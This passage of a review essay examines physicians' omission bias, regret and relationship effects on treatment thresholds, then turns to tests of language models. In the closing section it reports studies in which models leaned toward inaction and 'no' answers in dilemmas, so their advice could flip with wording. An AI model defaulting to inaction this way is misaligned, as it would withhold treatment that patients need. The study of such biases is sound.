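If doctors are afraid of regret, the fear should affect their treatment thresholds. Let R_o be the regret a doctor expects to feel if she withholds treatment from a patient who turns out to have the disease. Let R_c be the regret she expects if she treats a patient who turns out not to have it. Waiting then has an expected regret of pR_o, and treating has an expected regret of (1 − p)R_c. Treating is the choice with less expected regret when p exceeds

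R_c/(R_o + R_c) = 1/(1 + R_o/R_c).

This is the ordinary threshold formula with regrets in place of benefit and harm. If a doctor's regrets are in proportion to the medical stakes, the two thresholds are equal, and regret does not harm her patients. Suppose instead that a drug does nine times as much good to a sick patient as harm to a well one, but she would regret a missed case only three times as much as a needless treatment. Her threshold is then 25% instead of 10%, so she leaves patients with risks between 10% and 25% untreated.

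Djulbegovic and colleagues (2014) compared this formula with the choices of 41 people, all but two of them practicing physicians. Each considered three cases of suspected pulmonary embolism and three of acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer that might relapse. Each set had a standard case, one whose treatment had more harm relative to its benefit, and one whose treatment had less. The participants said whether they would treat and marked on two sliding scales how much they would regret each kind of error. The table gives their median regret ratios and the resulting thresholds.

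| Case | Would treat | Regret of omission relative to commission | Regret-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, standard | 98% | 3.18 | 24% |
| Embolism, riskier treatment | 39% | 0.98 | 51% |
| Embolism, safer treatment | 100% | 5.26 | 16% |
| Leukemia, standard | 66% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Leukemia, riskier treatment | 20% | 0.50 | 67% |
| Leukemia, safer treatment | 88% | 1.94 | 34% |

These doctors' aversion to causing harm varied with the treatment's risk. In the standard embolism case, they expected to regret a missed clot about three times as much as a needless treatment. When the treatment was riskier, they expected to regret the two errors about equally. The probability of an embolism was 50% in all three versions, so a treatment threshold of 51% means the typical doctor was close to undecided. The group did split, with 39% favoring treatment.

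The doctors were still more reluctant to treat than the published evidence justified. Based on the benefits and harms in the literature, treatment was the better choice in all six cases, yet 61% withheld the riskier treatment for embolism and 80% withheld it for leukemia. Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had told participants before the standard cases the probability above which they should treat, and 71% said they knew the principles of decision analysis. The doctors may have given extra weight to harm from treatment, or they may not have believed the figures.

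Djulbegovic and colleagues also tested a third formula, based on the theory that people combine quick, emotional judgment with slower calculation. It starts from the ordinary threshold, T, and adjusts it for regret:

T × [1 + (γ/(2(1 − γ))) × (R_c/H) × (1 − R_o/R_c)].

Here H is the published harm of treatment, and γ, which runs from 0 to 1, is the influence of quick judgment. If γ is 0, the ordinary threshold applies. Otherwise the threshold rises when the doctor would regret commission more than omission, and falls when she would regret omission more. Across all 246 decisions, the ordinary threshold matched 68%, the regret-based threshold 76% and the combined one 85%. (The paper gives odds ratios of 1.75 for the combined model against the ordinary one and 2.61 against the regret-based one, but its confidence intervals and counts make sense only if those two numbers are swapped.)

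Regret helped predict what doctors chose, but that doesn't prove it influenced them, because they reported their regrets and their choices in the same survey. A doctor who has already decided to wait may well report that she would regret treating needlessly.

Yang, Hanoch and colleagues (2025), in *Medical decision‐making under risk and uncertainty*, measured regret as a personality trait. They asked 96 English anesthetists how likely they would be to take on three cases: removing organs from a brain-dead donor, a hernia repair in an obese man with kidney trouble, and an emergency operation on a choking three-year-old. Anesthetists who were generally more prone to regret were less willing to proceed in every case, while their appetite for risk made no clear difference. The five-question regret scale was barely reliable (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.56). Also, an anesthetist who declines a hernia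 repair may be leaving it to a colleague who does more of them, which could be safer for the patient.

### What doctors say about treatment harm

When Sreeramareddy and colleagues interviewed doctors about suspected tuberculosis, the doctors reported more regret over a death from failing to treat than over one from unjustified treatment, the opposite of omission bias. The median doctor in India rated a missed case as 8 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, compared with 2 times in Pakistan and 1.4 times in Bangladesh. Adding regret to the doctors' own estimates of death and illness lowered the calculated treatment threshold only from 2.9% to 2%.

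However, a doctor can regard a missed case as the worse error and still wait too long. Sreeramareddy and colleagues cite an earlier study in Rwanda, in which doctors' intuitive threshold for treating tuberculosis was 52.5%, while the threshold based on published data was 2.8%. Doctors who wait may be following the rules rather than showing omission bias, since several national guidelines recommend finding the bacteria before starting treatment. Some of the South Asian doctors' apparent caution may also come from the rating scale. They rated each error on a ten-point scale, which leaves little room for a ratio above 10, while published data implied a ratio of 16.

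In *How are treatment decisions for myocardial infarction made*, Scott, Selman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 senior doctors and 14 patients from four British hospital trusts to find out why people with chronic kidney disease are less likely than others to get standard treatment after a heart attack. Some of these treatments can damage the kidneys, or doctors fear they can. Several doctors said they worried more about causing harm through treatment than about harm from inaction, and many described treatment harm as their fault. "Every percent off that eGFR we're going to be killing them," said one cardiologist, referring to a measure of kidney function. Doctors who were not kidney specialists found it especially hard to think that they might cause someone to need dialysis.

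The doctors focused on the risks of treatment when discussing their own decisions, but more often complained of delay and reluctance to act when discussing their colleagues' decisions. One would expect this if responsibility for a harm, as well as its size, makes doctors cautious.

The interviews can't show how much treatment patients lose as a result, because the doctors were recalling past cases or imagining new ones, and their caution had other possible sources. Most large heart-attack trials excluded people with kidney disease, so nobody knows precisely how much treatment benefits them. Specialists also disagreed about the harm from the dye used in heart scans. Kidney doctors said they didn't see serious damage from it, while surgeons said they had. The caution did not come from the patients. Only one of the 14 reported having been involved in the treatment decision, and most of them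 cared mainly about staying independent.

### After a patient bleeds

The best evidence on actual prescribing comes from Ontario. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) studied a decision much like the one about the suspected clot. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. Warfarin, an anticoagulant, lowers the risk of stroke but can cause severe bleeding. At the time, only 30% to 60% of suitable patients took it.

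Choudhry and colleagues studied 530 physicians who had a patient hospitalized with a major bleed while on warfarin, and who treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in the three months before and after. Warfarin use fell from 48.5% among the physicians' last new patients before the bleed to 41.9% among their first new patients after it. Among 704 physicians who had a patient suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin, use hardly changed (36.9% before and 35.9% after). The researchers also compared the last new patients before each type of event with patients seen later in the year. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means that physicians prescribed less warfarin than before the event.

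| Days after the event | Odds ratio after a bleed (95% interval) | Odds ratio after a stroke (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62–1.00) | 0.95 (0.75–1.19) |
| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46–0.79) | 1.05 (0.82–1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46–0.81) | 1.22 (0.96–1.55) |
| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54–0.97) | 1.23 (0.96–1.58) |

At its largest, the effect meant that about 12 fewer patients per 100 received warfarin. More than 90% of the patients were at high risk of stroke under guidelines, so many of those who didn't receive warfarin probably needed it.

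The study's design makes it likely that the bleed caused the drop in warfarin prescribing. Choudhry and colleagues compared each physician's prescribing before and after the bleed, so differences in training or style between doctors can't explain the drop. The physicians didn't prescribe fewer ACE inhibitors, which are common heart and blood-pressure drugs, and this suggests they hadn't become warier of drugs in general. Physicians whose patients had strokes didn't cut back on warfarin, as they should have if all of Ontario had been turning away from it. The drop was smaller in the first three months, perhaps because some doctors took a while to hear about the bleed.

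The records can't show why the physicians changed. Choudhry and colleagues suggest two explanations. A dramatic bleed is easy to remember, so a doctor may overestimate how often bleeds happen. Or she may judge the risk correctly but want to avoid the act that would cause her the most regret, a motive the physician Alvan Feinstein called the "chagrin factor". An accurate risk estimate would help a doctor who overestimates the risk, but it might not change the decision of one who dreads another bleed.

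The apparent lack of a response to strokes is also uncertain, because the study could reliably detect only a 30% or larger increase in the odds of prescribing. By the last three months of the year, the odds had risen by 23% after a stroke, though this could be chance. The data don't exclude an odds ratio of about 1.39, which would be as strong a response as the 0.72 after a bleed. The difference between the responses to strokes and bleeds is much clearer at 91 to 180 days. Physicians may therefore learn from both kinds of harm, but more slowly or weakly from the kind they didn't cause.

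### After a difficult birth

Obstetricians seem more likely to switch delivery methods after complications with either one. Manasvini Singh's 2021 study in *Science* covered 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two US hospitals over 21 years. According to UMass Amherst, Singh's university, physicians whose last cesarean had complications were 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to deliver the next baby vaginally. After complications in a vaginal delivery, they were 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely to perform a cesarean next. The ranges reflect different statistical models. In relative terms, the largest estimates were almost the same, at 3.4% and 3.6% respectively.

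A causal reading of the switching is plausible because one woman's hemorrhage has almost no bearing on how the next woman should give birth, and the order in which patients arrive is mainly chance. In *Physicians’ flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary on the study, Li and Colby (2021) add that only the most recent delivery mattered. The switching was stronger after more severe complications and disappeared when the two deliveries were more than 72 hours apart. It persisted after Singh accounted for fatigue, patient volume and scheduled cesareans. More experienced physicians switched more, and switching led to slightly worse outcomes for mothers and babies.

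A cesarean is the more invasive option, so omission bias would predict that doctors switch away from it more readily than from vaginal delivery. The evidence is mixed. The percentage-point estimates are larger after a cesarean, but Li and Colby describe the effect as larger after a complicated vaginal delivery. In The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, Singh describes the pattern as overcorrection after a bad outcome, which is consistent with switching in either direction.

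Li and Colby mention that the overcorrection could come from the vividness of a recent emergency or from a nervous physician looking harder for signs that the other method is needed. Regret could also explain it, but nobody asked the physicians how they felt.

The effect on births lasted three days at most, while the effect on warfarin prescribing lasted most of a year. An obstetrician soon delivers another baby without trouble, which may restore her confidence. A physician who stops prescribing warfarin has fewer chances to see patients do well on it.

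### Too much treatment and the status quo

Doctors also order many tests that they shouldn't. In the hospital studied by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, most heart-attack tests were not worth their cost, even though doctors left some high-risk patients untested. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck et al., 2016) found a similar mixture in scans for pulmonary embolism. Doctors differed greatly in how often they scanned similar patients, and they didn't prioritize the patients at highest risk, which cut the share of scans that found a clot by a third. The paper estimated that scanning the wrong patients cost more than scanning too many.

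Overtreatment counts against the idea that doctors generally prefer inaction, but it doesn't prove commission bias. A doctor may scan a low-risk patient because she misjudges the risk, because the hospital earns money from scans, or because she fears a lawsuit. She may also be right to treat many people who turn out to be well, if missing a case is much worse than treating someone needlessly.

Evidence of status quo bias in physicians has also weakened. In a much-cited 1995 experiment, Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir described a patient with hip arthritis whose doctor was about to refer him to a surgeon. When physicians could add one new painkiller to the referral, 47% did so, but when they could choose between two, only 28% prescribed either. Redelmeier and Shafir thought the harder choice made physicians keep the existing plan.

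A later study failed to replicate this, and a larger trial found the opposite. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 402 US physicians to see either one alternative to the current plan or several. The trial used an updated version of the hip case and a new case in which a patient with back pain asks for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggests one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead. Overall, physicians chose an alternative in 62.1% of decisions when they had several and 44.0% when they had one.

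| Case | One alternative | Two or more alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hip arthritis (1995) | 47% | 28% |
| Hip arthritis (Altinger and colleagues) | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain (Altinger and colleagues) | 30.5% | 56.4% |

Random picking could explain why physicians chose an alternative more often when there were more of them, but not why three or four alternatives had no more effect than two in the back-pain case. The trial has some weaknesses. The researchers dropped 49 people after randomization for rushing or failing attention checks, and the remaining groups differed in their share of women (58% with one alternative, 41% with more).

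The trial is strong evidence that extra options don't generally drive doctors back to the existing plan. It is weaker evidence about status quo bias, because no version of either case made the anti-inflammatory drug the current plan and oxycodone the alternative. When offered one alternative, nearly 70% of physicians continued the opioid. That could be status quo bias, or they may have believed the opioid was the better drug or wanted to give the patient what he asked for. It was not omission bias, since continuing the opioid meant writing a prescription.

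### When doctors hold back and when they act

Some leanings that look like omission bias may come from a lack of diagnostic skill. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2026), in *Doctor Decision-Making and Patient Outcomes*, review economists' research on why doctors treat similar patients differently. In a 2024 version of the review, *First Do No Harm?*, they set out a simple model. A doctor gets an impression of how much a patient needs intensive treatment. On average the impression is 1 for patients who need it and 0 for those who don't, but it contains errors, which are smaller the greater her skill, s. If she cares only about her patients, she should treat when the impression exceeds

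1/2 + b/s².

Here b is positive if treating everyone would do more harm than good, and negative if the reverse is true. The less skilled she is, the further she should go in the direction given by b's sign.

Suppose b is 1. A doctor with a skill of 2 treats when her impression exceeds 0.75, and she treats 69% of the patients who need it. A doctor with a skill of 1 treats only when her impression exceeds 1.5, and she treats 31% of them. Both treat about 7% of the patients who don't need it. The two doctors weigh harms the same way. The less skilled one is right to be more cautious, even if she seems timid, because she is less able to tell who needs treatment. If b were −1, both would treat about 93% of the patients who need it, but the less skilled doctor would treat 69% of those who don't, compared with her colleague's 31%.

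Currie and colleagues describe a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu of radiologists who checked chest X-rays for pneumonia. The hospital assigned the X-rays roughly at random, so the radiologists saw similar patients. They differed greatly in skill and somewhat less in their thresholds for diagnosing it.

Doctors also differ in how aggressively they treat patients, and aggressive treatment sometimes helps. The review describes research by Cutler and colleagues on "cowboys", who treat more aggressively than guidelines recommend, and "comforters", who favor palliative care for severely ill patients. Among heart-attack patients, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of cowboys was associated with 13% higher annual spending but no change in survival. However, *Physician Practice Style and Patient Health Outcomes*, by Currie, Macleod and Van Parys, found that Florida heart-attack patients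 with more aggressive providers had higher costs and better outcomes than other patients at the same hospital in the same year.

Doctors seem most likely to withhold treatment when they would feel responsible for any harm it caused and would have to deal with that harm alone. The British doctors Scott and colleagues interviewed took more risks when they had support. Surgeons were more willing to operate if the hospital had a good kidney unit and intensive care. Some cardiologists avoided drugs that might harm the kidneys because patients couldn't get appointments to have their kidney function checked. That caution may be reasonable, since these drugs are more dangerous without monitoring. Talking to colleagues also eased doctors' fear of causing harm and spread the emotional burden if something went wrong.

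Doctors lean toward acting when a missed disease is deadly and the treatment is familiar, as in the standard embolism case. They do so too when their last bad outcome followed a decision to wait. Payment can encourage action as well. Some specialists may expect to regret inaction more than action. Yang and colleagues cite two studies in which surgeons were more likely to regret not operating than operating.

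## How relationships change physicians' judgments of risk

A doctor's relationship with a patient can change her tolerance for risk, her estimate of it or her concern for the patient's trust. She can also learn something useful from the relationship, such as what he wants or whether he will take his tablets.

### Choosing for oneself and for a patient

The simplest way to vary a doctor's relationship to the patient is to ask the doctor to imagine being the patient. In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, Ubel and colleagues (2011) surveyed US primary care physicians about two hypothetical illnesses. For each, one option gave a better chance of survival but could have unpleasant side effects. The researchers randomly assigned physicians either to choose a treatment as if they were the patient or to recommend one to a patient.

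In the first case, 242 physicians considered two operations for colon cancer. The one with the lower death rate left some patients with complications such as a colostomy. Of the physicians choosing for themselves, 37.8% chose the operation with the higher death rate, while 24.5% of those advising a patient recommended it.

Another 698 physicians imagined a strain of avian flu that kills 10% of the people it infects. An immunoglobulin treatment would halve the flu's harms but, according to Sleep Review's *Making a recommendation changes how doctors think about medical choices*, would also kill 1% of patients and permanently paralyze 4%. 62.9% of physicians refused the treatment for themselves, while 48.5% advised a patient to go without it.

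MJA InSight+ (2011) reports that the researchers suggested two biases might affect physicians' choices for themselves: omission bias and betrayal aversion, a special dislike of harm from something that is supposed to protect us. Omission bias can't easily explain the cancer result, because both options were operations.

Omission bias could explain the flu result, but so could a dread of paralysis. Treating 100 infected people would prevent five deaths, cause one, and leave four people paralyzed. A physician who thinks paralysis is clearly worse than death can refuse the treatment without any omission bias. If she thinks paralysis is half as bad as death, the treatment does as much harm as three deaths and prevents five. Leaving aside hospital stays, she would then refuse only if she counted harm from treatment at least 5/3 times as heavily as harm from the flu.

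The results also don't show which group chose better. The patient was imaginary, so the physicians advising him had no special knowledge of what he wanted. But they may have hesitated to impose their own fear of paralysis on a stranger, and survival is a reasonable guess at what most strangers want. Ubel told American Medical News (2011) that he expects doctors' recommendations to be sometimes, but not always, more dispassionate than their own choices, and therefore better. Timothy Quill, who wrote an accompanying editorial, advised doctors who notice a gap between what they recommend and what they would choose for themselves to check for bias.

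Patients often ask a doctor, "What would you do?" In the Associated Press article *Doctors choose riskier care for themselves* (2011), Ubel warns that the answer reflects the doctor's values and suggests that patients ask for the doctor's reasons. Developers who collect clinician feedback should be just as careful with their questions. If their raters resembled these physicians, most would refuse the flu treatment when imagining themselves as the patient, but a slim majority would recommend it to someone else.

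Physicians are sometimes more willing to accept a treatment themselves than to recommend it to a patient. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 7% of physicians would accept an intensive cancer drug with a 1% chance of benefit, but only 3% would recommend it to a patient. Healthy people were more likely to recommend the drug (21%) than to accept it themselves (10%).

Physicians seem to want less treatment for themselves near the end of life than they give their patients. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* describes an Israeli study in which over two-thirds of physicians would not want a feeding tube if they had advanced dementia and trouble eating. It also cites research in which physicians chose palliative care more often for themselves than for their patients. One explanation it offers is that doctors feel pressure from social norms, the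 workplace and the patient's family when they treat patients, but not when they decide for themselves. If that is right, these pressures distort how doctors treat patients, and treatment records are a poor guide to what doctors think best.

Doctors don't always think through their own medical choices either. Only 26.9% of the Chinese health workers in *The Discrepancy Between Influenza Vaccine Recommendation and Uptake Among Healthcare Workers* had received a flu vaccine in the previous year. Of the 90 who had never had one, 51 said they forgot.

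### Parents, physicians and medical directors

In 2006, Brian Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues compared four roles by asking 2,399 laypeople, rather than doctors, to imagine being a patient, a parent deciding for a child, a physician treating one patient, or a medical director writing guidelines for many. Scientific American's *Which Flu Risk Would You Take?* describes one scenario, in which a flu outbreak carried a 10% chance of death and a new vaccine carried a 5% chance. The other scenario offered chemotherapy for a slow-growing cancer. In both, the active option was less dangerous.

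| Imagined role | Chose the vaccine | Chose chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 48% | 60% |
| Parent | 57% | 72% |
| Physician | 73% | 68% |
| Medical director | 63% | 68% |

People showed less omission bias in all three roles that involved responsibility for someone else. The physician's role reduced it most for the vaccine, while the parent's role reduced it slightly more than the physician's for chemotherapy. Spranca and colleagues had found omission bias of about the same size in the patient's and physician's roles, but they tested only 48 people.

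The researchers' explanation was that responsibility for others encourages "big picture" thinking about difficult trade-offs. Zikmund-Fisher concluded that clinicians should coach patients to think the same way. Emotional distance is a less likely explanation, because people in the responsible roles reported stronger emotions than those who imagined being the patient, and people with stronger emotions were more likely to choose treatment. Parents are also closer to the patient than physicians or medical directors, yet they too accepted the active option more often than people did for themselves.

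*Gambling on others' health* (Loued-Khenissi and Corradi-Dell'Acqua, 2024) also counts against the idea that attachment generally makes people hold back. In this survey, 344 laypeople considered imaginary diseases that threatened themselves, a loved one or a stranger. They could do nothing, pay for a treatment that would certainly make the disease milder, or pay a tenth of their monthly income for a gamble on avoiding it. They chose to pay for one of the treatments 94% of the time for a loved one, 88% for themselves and 48% for a stranger. Much of the difference for strangers probably reflects reluctance to spend money on them, which is less of an issue for a doctor writing a prescription.

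Loued-Khenissi and Corradi-Dell'Acqua also cite meta-analyses in which people made more cautious medical choices for others than for themselves. Caution here means avoiding risk, which often requires action, as in Zikmund-Fisher's experiment, where the vaccine was the cautious choice.

These experiments show that a person's role can change how much risk they accept, but none compares patients a doctor has known for years with patients she has just met. They therefore don't show whether the physician in the emergency department would fear a bleed more in a patient she knows well than in a stranger.

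### Predicting how long a patient will live

Estimates of risk are easier to check because researchers can compare them with what happened. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, asked 343 doctors how long 468 patients would live. The doctors had just referred these patients to hospice programs in Chicago and had known them for an average of three years. They gave their estimates to the researchers rather than the patients, so they had no need to soften the news.

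Half the patients died within 24 days. Christakis and Lamont counted a prediction as accurate if the patient's actual survival was between 67% and 133% of the predicted time. By that standard, 20% of predictions were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. On average, doctors predicted 5.3 times the actual survival.

Christakis and Lamont found that doctors who knew their patients better made less accurate predictions. They suggest that a doctor with less contact may be less personally invested in the outcome, and they recommend seeking second opinions. Julia Smith, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, describes treating a woman with metastatic breast cancer who came to the hospital with a bleeding stomach. Smith was optimistic and didn't want to scare her, so she did not discuss resuscitation. That night the woman went into shock and doctors put her on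 a ventilator, which left her husband devastated and angry.

In Christakis and Lamont's main estimate for length of relationship, each additional year that a doctor had known a patient raised the odds of a prediction that was too pessimistic, rather than accurate, by 12% (95% interval 2% to 22%). If the effect compounds, ten years would roughly triple those odds. Doctors who had examined the patient more recently were also more likely to be too pessimistic. Attachment like Smith's should instead make doctors too hopeful. Worry might explain the pessimism, or doctors may be struck by the contrast between a dying patient and the healthier person they remember.

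The study could also have missed the most hopeful doctors. It included only patients who entered hospice, and a doctor who can't admit that a longtime patient is dying may never refer him. The study's standard for accuracy also treats small differences as errors when death is close. Zhong and Lynn, in *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, object that patients and families may not care much about the difference between two days and four.

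A long relationship also gives a doctor evidence of changes that one who sees the patient only once could easily miss. According to *Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network*, general practitioners judge that a patient is nearing death partly from a growing need for care and fewer social contacts, while formal tools tend to neglect psychological and social factors.

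Christakis and Lamont's study does not separate this knowledge from attachment, because only one doctor made a prediction for each patient. Researchers could separate them better by having a patient's regular doctor and a doctor who doesn't know the patient make independent predictions from the same chart, then checking both against the outcome. Mullainathan and Obermeyer similarly used outcomes to distinguish doctors' mistakes from their superior knowledge when testing for heart attacks.

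In later studies, doctors were sometimes too pessimistic about patients they knew. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists predicted the survival of 200 of their own patients. They underestimated it in 43.5% of cases and overestimated it in 23%. In *Physicians’ clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients*, by contrast, 59% of predictions were too optimistic. Across the studies in *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, the median prediction ranged from 86 days below the median survival to 93 days above it. A developer who shortened every estimate to correct for attached doctors' assumed optimism would have made many of the eight oncologists' predictions worse.

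Doctors can predict well for people they barely know. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) covers predictions for 1,833 patients with advanced cancer in England and Wales. In 80% of cases, the doctor had known the patient for less than a week or had never met them. On average, doctors put the chance of surviving 60 days at 43.1%, and 43.2% survived that long. But most of these doctors worked in palliative care, so their experience may explain their accuracy better than their lack of a relationship with the patient does. Only 2% of the predictions concerned patients the doctor had known for three months or more, which is too few to learn much about long relationships.

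### Hobbies and nicknames

One way to isolate distortion in doctors' risk judgments is to give them personal details about a patient that have no bearing on the patient's health. A 2025 trial used this method, according to its registry entry, University of Maryland's *How Clinical and Personal Information Shape Physicians' Risk Judgments*. The investigators planned to recruit 300 emergency physicians, cardiologists and hospitalists (internists who work mainly in hospitals).

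Each physician was to assess eight fictional patients with chest pain, who varied in race, gender and risk factors for heart disease. For each patient, the physician would estimate the chance of a major cardiac event within six weeks and choose either a test or routine follow-up. One randomly chosen group of physicians would also see personal information about every patient, such as a nickname or hobbies. The trial was also designed to test whether these details change the influence of race and gender on the estimates, since a doctor who sees a patient as an individual might rely less on stereotypes.

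The benchmark was the HEART score, which estimates cardiac risk from a patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Its estimates are 0.9% to 1.7% for the low-risk patients and 12% to 16.6% for the medium-risk ones. Because physicians are randomly assigned to see personal details or not, a reliable difference between the two groups of physicians would show that those details changed their judgment without adding medical evidence.

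The trial's main measure is the size of a physician's error, regardless of direction, which could be misleading. Suppose physicians put a low-risk patient's chance of a cardiac event at 10% without personal details and 6% with them. Their error would shrink, even though a personal detail such as a nickname is not evidence of cardiac risk. The University of Maryland investigators also planned to analyze the direction of errors, which would help detect such a shift.

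The registry lists the trial as completed but contains no results. Even a clear result would only show how physicians judge risk after reading a few lines about a stranger, and might not apply to a patient they have looked after for twenty years.

### Stopping a drug

Doctors' concern about their relationships with patients is easiest to study in decisions about deprescribing, which means stopping or reducing drugs that no longer do a patient enough good. Renewing a prescription takes little effort, but stopping one can upset a patient who believes the drug helps.

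*Ethical Aspects of Physician Decision-Making for Deprescribing Among Older Adults With Dementia* (2023) reports a survey in which US primary care physicians considered an older patient with moderate dementia who was taking a drug that either might cause harm or had no evidence of benefit. The analysis covered 689 physicians' rankings of nine possible barriers to stopping the drug. The two greatest barriers were a report from the patient or family that the drug relieved symptoms, and the fact that another physician had prescribed it. The patient's ability to easily afford the drug ranked lowest.

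These rankings combine information with social discomfort. A daughter who says the drug helps her father may be giving evidence that it works. She may also be expressing a wish that the doctor should consider, or the doctor may want to avoid an argument with her. The physician who prescribed the drug may have had a good reason, or the current doctor may be afraid of offending a colleague. The survey does not separate these possibilities.

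Doctors may also misjudge what patients want. Weir, Vidonscky Lüthold and colleagues surveyed 65 Swiss patients aged 65 or older who took at least five drugs, along with their ten general practitioners (GPs). Thirty-eight percent of the patients wanted to stop or reduce at least one drug, and GPs wanted to do so for 35% of all the patients. But patient and GP both wanted this in only eight cases, and they chose the same drug in only one.

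If patients' and GPs' preferences were unrelated, both would want a reduction in about nine cases by chance. GPs' main reason for not deprescribing (83%) was a belief that the patient wanted to continue. Yet, judging by the figures, about 17 of the 42 patients whose GPs wanted no reduction would have liked to cut back on something. A GP could still have been right about a particular drug, since a patient might want to stop a blood-pressure tablet but keep a sleeping pill.

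Many of the patients believed that doctors prescribe only necessary drugs. Trust can therefore keep a patient on a drug that neither person especially wants, because the doctor assumes the patient wants it and the patient assumes the doctor thinks it is needed. Weir and colleagues also studied how trust was related to deprescribing preferences, but with only 65 patients, the study could reliably detect only a strong relationship. A decision aid could at least ask patients which drugs they would like to stop, so that their doctors don't have to guess.

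Some doctors may avoid stopping a drug because they fear a complaint, and that fear has some basis. In *Lessons learned from Canadian family physicians deprescribing medications in older adults*, Smith, Sadowski and colleagues found 31 complaints and lawsuits, closed between 2018 and 2022, related to deprescribing by family doctors. Experts criticized the deprescribing care in half of the cases, but patients or families sometimes complained even when the doctor had stopped the drug safely.

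Thirty-one cases in five years is not many, but calculating a risk would require knowing how many drugs doctors stopped. There is also no matching count of cases in which doctors wrongly continued a drug, so the number doesn't show that stopping is more dangerous for the doctor. The experts wanted doctors to assess the patient carefully, reduce the drug gradually with follow-up, and explain the plan to the patient and to anyone authorized to decide on the patient's behalf. These steps would help patients as well as protect doctors.

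The treatment threshold should account for a patient's loss of trust, but it should account for the harm a complaint does to the doctor only if that harm also affects the patient's care. Doctors' decisions alone can't show whether they were trying to avoid a loss of trust or a complaint.

### Treating relatives

Family ties make all these pressures stronger. *Examining Physicians' Approaches to Treating Relatives in Primary Health Care Centers* (Alhamdan, Aloudah and Alrajhi, 2024) cites a study of a US community hospital in which family members had asked 99% of physicians for medical help. Relatives had asked 83% of the physicians for prescriptions and 80% for a diagnosis. The American Medical Association's ethics code allows doctors to treat immediate family in emergencies or isolated places until another doctor is available.

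Alhamdan and colleagues interviewed 19 family physicians in Saudi Arabia, with between 3 and 20 years of experience, about treating relatives and friends. One said that if a relative's treatment went wrong, "I will somehow have self-blame", even if the relative blamed nobody. With a stranger, the same physician would be satisfied with having done their best. This comes close to describing anticipated regret that varies with the relationship. The researchers also report that fear of blame leads physicians to decline requests to treat relatives and friends.

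Other physicians described the opposite error. One spoke of the "syndrome of the recommended patient", in which a doctor complicates a simple illness in someone they know by ordering too many tests or treatments. Several also felt unable to refuse a request because refusing would damage their own or their family's reputation. So a close relationship can lead a doctor to do too much or to refuse to treat at all.

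Family ties can also reduce what a doctor learns about a patient. The physicians worried that relatives might be less honest with them than with a doctor they did not know. For example, a patient may hide heavy drinking from a cousin who is a doctor but admit it to an unfamiliar one, so the cousin would have less information about the risk despite knowing the patient better.

The interviews can't show how often any of this harms patients, because the physicians described their experiences and fears without any record of how their relatives fared. The interviews also don't separate the effects of affection from those of the circumstances of treatment. Relatives often ask for help outside working hours, when a doctor may have no chart, equipment or colleague to consult and might make mistakes with any patient.

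## Whether AI systems absorb these tendencies

An AI decision aid could pick up clinicians' tendencies from recorded decisions, clinician feedback, general text or what a clinician types into the prompt. The best evidence concerns the last two, and most of it comes from testing language models on moral dilemmas or written cases. Many of the models tested are already at least a generation old.

### Omission bias in language models

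Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked several language models to make or advise on decisions in 22 realistic dilemmas and compared their answers with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that pitted self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would do more good overall, they usually endorsed inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than people did. A second, preregistered experiment with nearly 500 people gave the same result.

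In the second experiment, most models also leaned toward answering "no", a bias that people did not share. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4o as the exception. Because of this bias, a model's advice could reverse with the wording of the question. Suppose one physician asks whether to start heparin and another asks whether to hold off. A model with omission bias would tell both to wait, but a model that leans toward "no" would tell the first to wait and the second to treat.

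PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models still showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas, while people did not. But Cheung and colleagues compared the models with the general public, so their results don't show whether models are more biased than physicians.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test from 218 paired frames. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. In the first frame, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. In separate conversations, the model must answer yes or no to having the friend kill the deer and to stopping the friend. To end the deer's suffering in both frames, it must answer yes to the first question and no to the second. If it answers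 no to both, the deer is left to suffer in the first frame but killed quickly in the second.

Lee and colleagues report three rates. The omission bias rate is the share of pairs in which the model chooses inaction in both frames, and the action bias rate is the share in which it chooses action in both. The frame-consistent rate covers the remaining pairs, in which the model chooses the same outcome in both frames.

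| Model | Omission bias rate | Action bias rate | Frame-consistent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
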